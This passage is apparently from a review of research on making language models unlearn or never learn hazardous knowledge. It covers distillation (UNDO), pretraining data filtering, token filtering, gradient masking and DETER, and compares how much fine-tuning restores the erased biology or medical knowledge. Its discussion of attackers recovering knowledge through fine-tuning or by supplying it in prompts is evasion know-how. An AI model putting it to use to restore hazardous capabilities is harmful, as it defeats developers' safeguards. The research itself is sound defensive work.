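| AVCE | 8.2 | 14.5–17.2 | 0.18 |

The comparison is weaker evidence about robustness than the second column suggests. STEREO and AdvUnlearn failed at basic erasure, leaving about 70% of the objects recognisable before any attack. Both had done far better on single concepts in earlier models, and they may be unable to erase ten objects at once from SDXL. AVCE's audit score also needs caution because the method uses the audit's signal during training.

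The audit also gives the model part of the answer, as did the earlier tests that began from a partly denoised image. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions rest on one audit and three prompt attacks. They do not test whether AVCE's erasure survives further training.

### Copying the behaviour into a damaged network

Even a language model that behaves exactly as if it had never learned something can relearn it quickly. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using small models of 100 million parameters. They trained one model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another on only the English text to represent the ideal result of unlearning Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English one until the two made almost identical predictions on both languages.

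With further training on Korean, the bilingual model recovered the language much faster than the English model learned it. But a network that started from random weights and imitated the same English model learned Korean about as slowly as the English model did. The two imitators had behaved alike before this training, so the knowledge must have stayed in the bilingual model's weights. An experiment with arithmetic, in which the models had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, gave the same result.

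This suggests a way to make ordinary unlearning last. Training one model to imitate another's predictions is known as distillation, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues' method, UNDO, works as follows:

1. Apply an existing unlearning method, such as RMU, until the model no longer shows the unwanted ability. This model becomes the teacher.
2. Make a copy of the teacher and damage all its weights.
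3. Train the damaged copy to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on ordinary text.
4. Stop when the copy has regained at least 95% of the teacher's performance on what it should keep, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

The damage in step 2 mixes the weights with random noise $N$:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\beta N$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.50 with a noise value of 0.20 becomes 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212. Most of the change comes from shrinking the weight, and Lee and colleagues found that shrinking alone can work. If both settings are 1, the copy starts from noise alone.

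The copy relearns what the damage destroyed only from the teacher's outputs. If those outputs contain no Korean, the copy can't learn it, even if the teacher's weights still encode it. The first step therefore has to suppress the knowledge thoroughly in the teacher's outputs. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the teacher able to solve 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3% for a method that trains the model towards maximum uncertainty. Distilling from the RMU teacher gave a model that was less resistant to having the knowledge restored.

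Damaging the model more makes the unlearning last longer, but the repair then takes more computing. At UNDO's strongest setting, the model was as resistant to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and took 60% to 80% as much computing to produce. That saving is modest, since unlearning is meant to avoid retraining. UNDO also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. The method makes most sense for a developer who was going to distil the model anyway.

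On Gemma-2-2B, UNDO slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security in every configuration tested, but it lowered the MMLU score by an average of 4.88%. Other robust methods had a similar trade-off between resistance to relearning and MMLU performance. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to undertraining, since they distilled on an amount of text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining corpus. They did not test whether a full-length run would recover the lost performance.

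### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

Distillation works by keeping hidden knowledge out of a new network. A developer who has not yet trained the model can keep that knowledge out by filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each.

The filter has two stages. The first checks each document for key terms that a language model drew from 24,453 papers in WMDP's forget set for biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, pass without further checks. A small classifier then reads the rest and decides which to remove. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

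The researchers compared a strict filter, which skips the classifier and removes every document that the list flags, with a milder one that uses the classifier in the last phase of training. The strict filter removed 8.4% of the documents from the main phase and 9.4% from the last, and many of these were harmless. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier's precision is only 44% when it catches 98% of the hazardous documents, so more than half of the documents it flags are not hazardous.

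Choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, so O'Brien and colleagues kept only the 868 questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone. They also built a second test of 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance on this second test. Circuit breakers did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the second test. Filtering caused no measurable loss of unrelated abilities.

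O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned both kinds of model on the biology papers in WMDP's forget set, for a total of 305 million tokens over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood far more of this training than the models with circuit breakers did. The researchers report that earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled the circuit breakers but had no effect on the filtered models, which had no hidden knowledge to recover.

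This shows how much training a model needs when it really lacks the knowledge, which relearning tests usually don't show. The comparison somewhat favours the filter, because the filter's key terms came from the same papers that supplied the attack's training text and that the WMDP questions draw on.

Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is also a modest obstacle, since it took about 17 hours on two graphics cards. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting good training data. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble. It is not known how much of this material an attacker would need.

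Filtering offers no protection when the information is in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave the models each paper's abstract along with the question. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract, and in most tests the combination worked at least as well as either safeguard alone. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model and also supplied the abstracts, none of the safeguards worked.

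Filtering also doesn't seem to work on toxic language. In 2025, Pratyush Maini and co-authors trained models on data without toxic text, and after safety training those models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a fact comes from a few documents, while rudeness requires no precise knowledge and can be learned from almost any text. They also tried adding rewritten papers with false biology to the training data, but this did not suppress the knowledge further and often raised the filtered models' scores.

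### Filtering individual words

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) remove individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. A medical remark in a travel article can teach a model some medicine, but deleting the whole article would also remove its unrelated text. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, the most closely related field.

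A classifier first marks the medical tokens. It needs the context on both sides, because "virus" may refer to an illness or to software. Training can then use the marks in two ways. Loss masking leaves the text intact but gives the model no credit for predicting medical tokens. If $m_t$ is 0 for a marked token and 1 for any other, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The medical words remain in the model's context, however, so it may still learn something from them. The second way, removal, also replaces each marked token with a placeholder.

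For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens reduced the model's ability in biology less than removing documents did. The difference grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document removal. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

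Token filtering also resisted fine-tuning better. A model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as a model unlearned with RMU to predict medical text as well as the unfiltered model, and a model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many.

Token removal made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions, even though a model that knows no medicine might be expected to recognise them poorly. After refusal training, the token-filtered model declined held-out medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and it refused ordinary requests no more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learns to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. If so, it would be less able to treat two filtered subjects differently, and in their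 tests filtered models did have trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

Large developers already filter their pretraining data to some extent. O'Brien and colleagues cite documents in which OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic mention filtering out harmful content, and Rathi and Radford also cite Google DeepMind and Google's Gemma team. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the documents they cite gives precise details of what the developer removed, how much, by what method, or how well it worked.

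### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

All filters make mistakes, and a larger model may learn more from the documents they miss. Shilov and colleagues leave the unwanted material in the training data but direct what the model learns from it into a small set of reserved weights. After training they set those weights to zero. Their method, selective gradient masking, treats a document according to its label:

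| Label | During prediction | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | Whole model active | Reserved weights only |
| Safe | Reserved weights switched off | All other weights |
| Uncertain | Whole model active | All weights |

In the second row, the model learns to work without the reserved weights, so it still works after they are deleted. Mislabelled material falls in the third row. Once the reserved weights have learned a subject, unlabelled text on the same subject also mostly changes those weights.

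Shilov and colleagues measured this effect on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted language. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. A data filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data. The leak shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

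They then removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. One attention head out of 32 and 64 feed-forward units out of 4,096 in each block were enough to hold the biology knowledge. At any given level of general ability, the model retained less of this knowledge than models trained on filtered data, but reaching that level took about 5% more compute. Restoring the knowledge to the level of a model trained on unfiltered data took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning on biology, the same as after strict filtering. It took 85 million tokens after mild filtering and 13 million after RMU.

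The developer gets two models from one training run, one with the biology and one without. A company could give the first to vetted researchers and release the second. However, how well the deletion works depends on how well the knowledge was localised, and the experiments used models far smaller than current ones. Shilov and colleagues also expect that, as with filtering, users could supply the missing information in the prompt.

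### Unlearning while the model is still learning

A filter withholds unwanted text but gives the model no training signal about it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use some of the removed documents to train the model against the subject during pretraining. They also chose medicine as the target and trained models of up to 1.03 billion parameters:

1. Rank the documents by medical content and remove the highest-ranking ones, up to 20% of all tokens.
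2. Pretrain on the remaining documents in the ordinary way.
3. After every 50 steps, take one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, which make up 5% of the original tokens.

Leaving out the optimiser's adjustments, the two kinds of step are

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla \ell_{\text{keep}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla \ell_{\text{removed}}$$

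where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The factor $c$ was 5 for the smaller models and 3 for the largest, so a gradient of the same size moves a weight three to five times as far in the second kind of step.

Gradient ascent usually ruins a model that has already been trained, because nothing limits how high the loss can go. In Glarou and Jaggi's method, 50 ordinary training steps follow each ascent step and can repair the damage to other abilities. They also tested six losses more elaborate than gradient ascent on their smallest model, and gradient ascent gave the best balance.

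An optimiser keeps running averages of past gradients, and DETER keeps separate averages for the two kinds of step. When both kinds of step shared the same averages in the smallest model, its loss on biology abstracts rose by 25.6, compared with 0.57 with separate averages. The medical loss also rose much more with shared averages, but nearly all of that extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

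To measure resistance, the researchers fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
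| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, restoring the erased knowledge took about twenty times as much fine-tuning with DETER as with filtering alone. DETER's loss on general text was only 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's. Performance on biology declined more, as expected for a subject close to the erased one, but less than with token filtering or RMU.

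Both figures are very small. The 0.10 million tokens that undid filtering are about as long as one short novel, and 2.09 million are about as long as fifteen or twenty novels, which is 0.01% of the text used for pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi describe their budgets as small too, and none of the methods they tested prevented the knowledge from being restored. DETER's advantage on medical questions was also less clear. After a longer round of fine-tuning, the DETER model still did worse on them than the model with document filtering, but no worse than the one with token filtering.

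The increase with size is encouraging but uncertain, because the researchers pretrained each model only once and changed the settings for both DETER and token filtering at the largest size.

### Why the studies rank RMU differently

In the DETER experiments, Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model they had already trained on filtered data. The combination lasted 0.15 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million for document filtering alone, so RMU added only 0.05 million. Rathi and Radford found that filtering lasted longer than RMU, and in Shilov and colleagues' tests RMU gave way after about a seventh as many tokens as strict filtering. These results do not conflict with DETER's, because both studies used RMU instead of filtering rather than on top of it.

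The token counts also can't be compared across studies. Filtering failed after 0.10 million tokens in one study and 85 million or more in another, while *Deep Ignorance* reports resistance up to 305 million. Glarou and Jaggi stop when the model predicts medical papers well enough, and it can probably make much of that improvement by learning how such papers are worded. O'Brien and colleagues count correct answers to questions, which require particular facts. The models, subjects and filters differ as well. DETER's 2.09 million tokens therefore don't show that it is weaker than the filter in *Deep Ignorance*. Ranking them would require testing both on the same model with the same stopping point.
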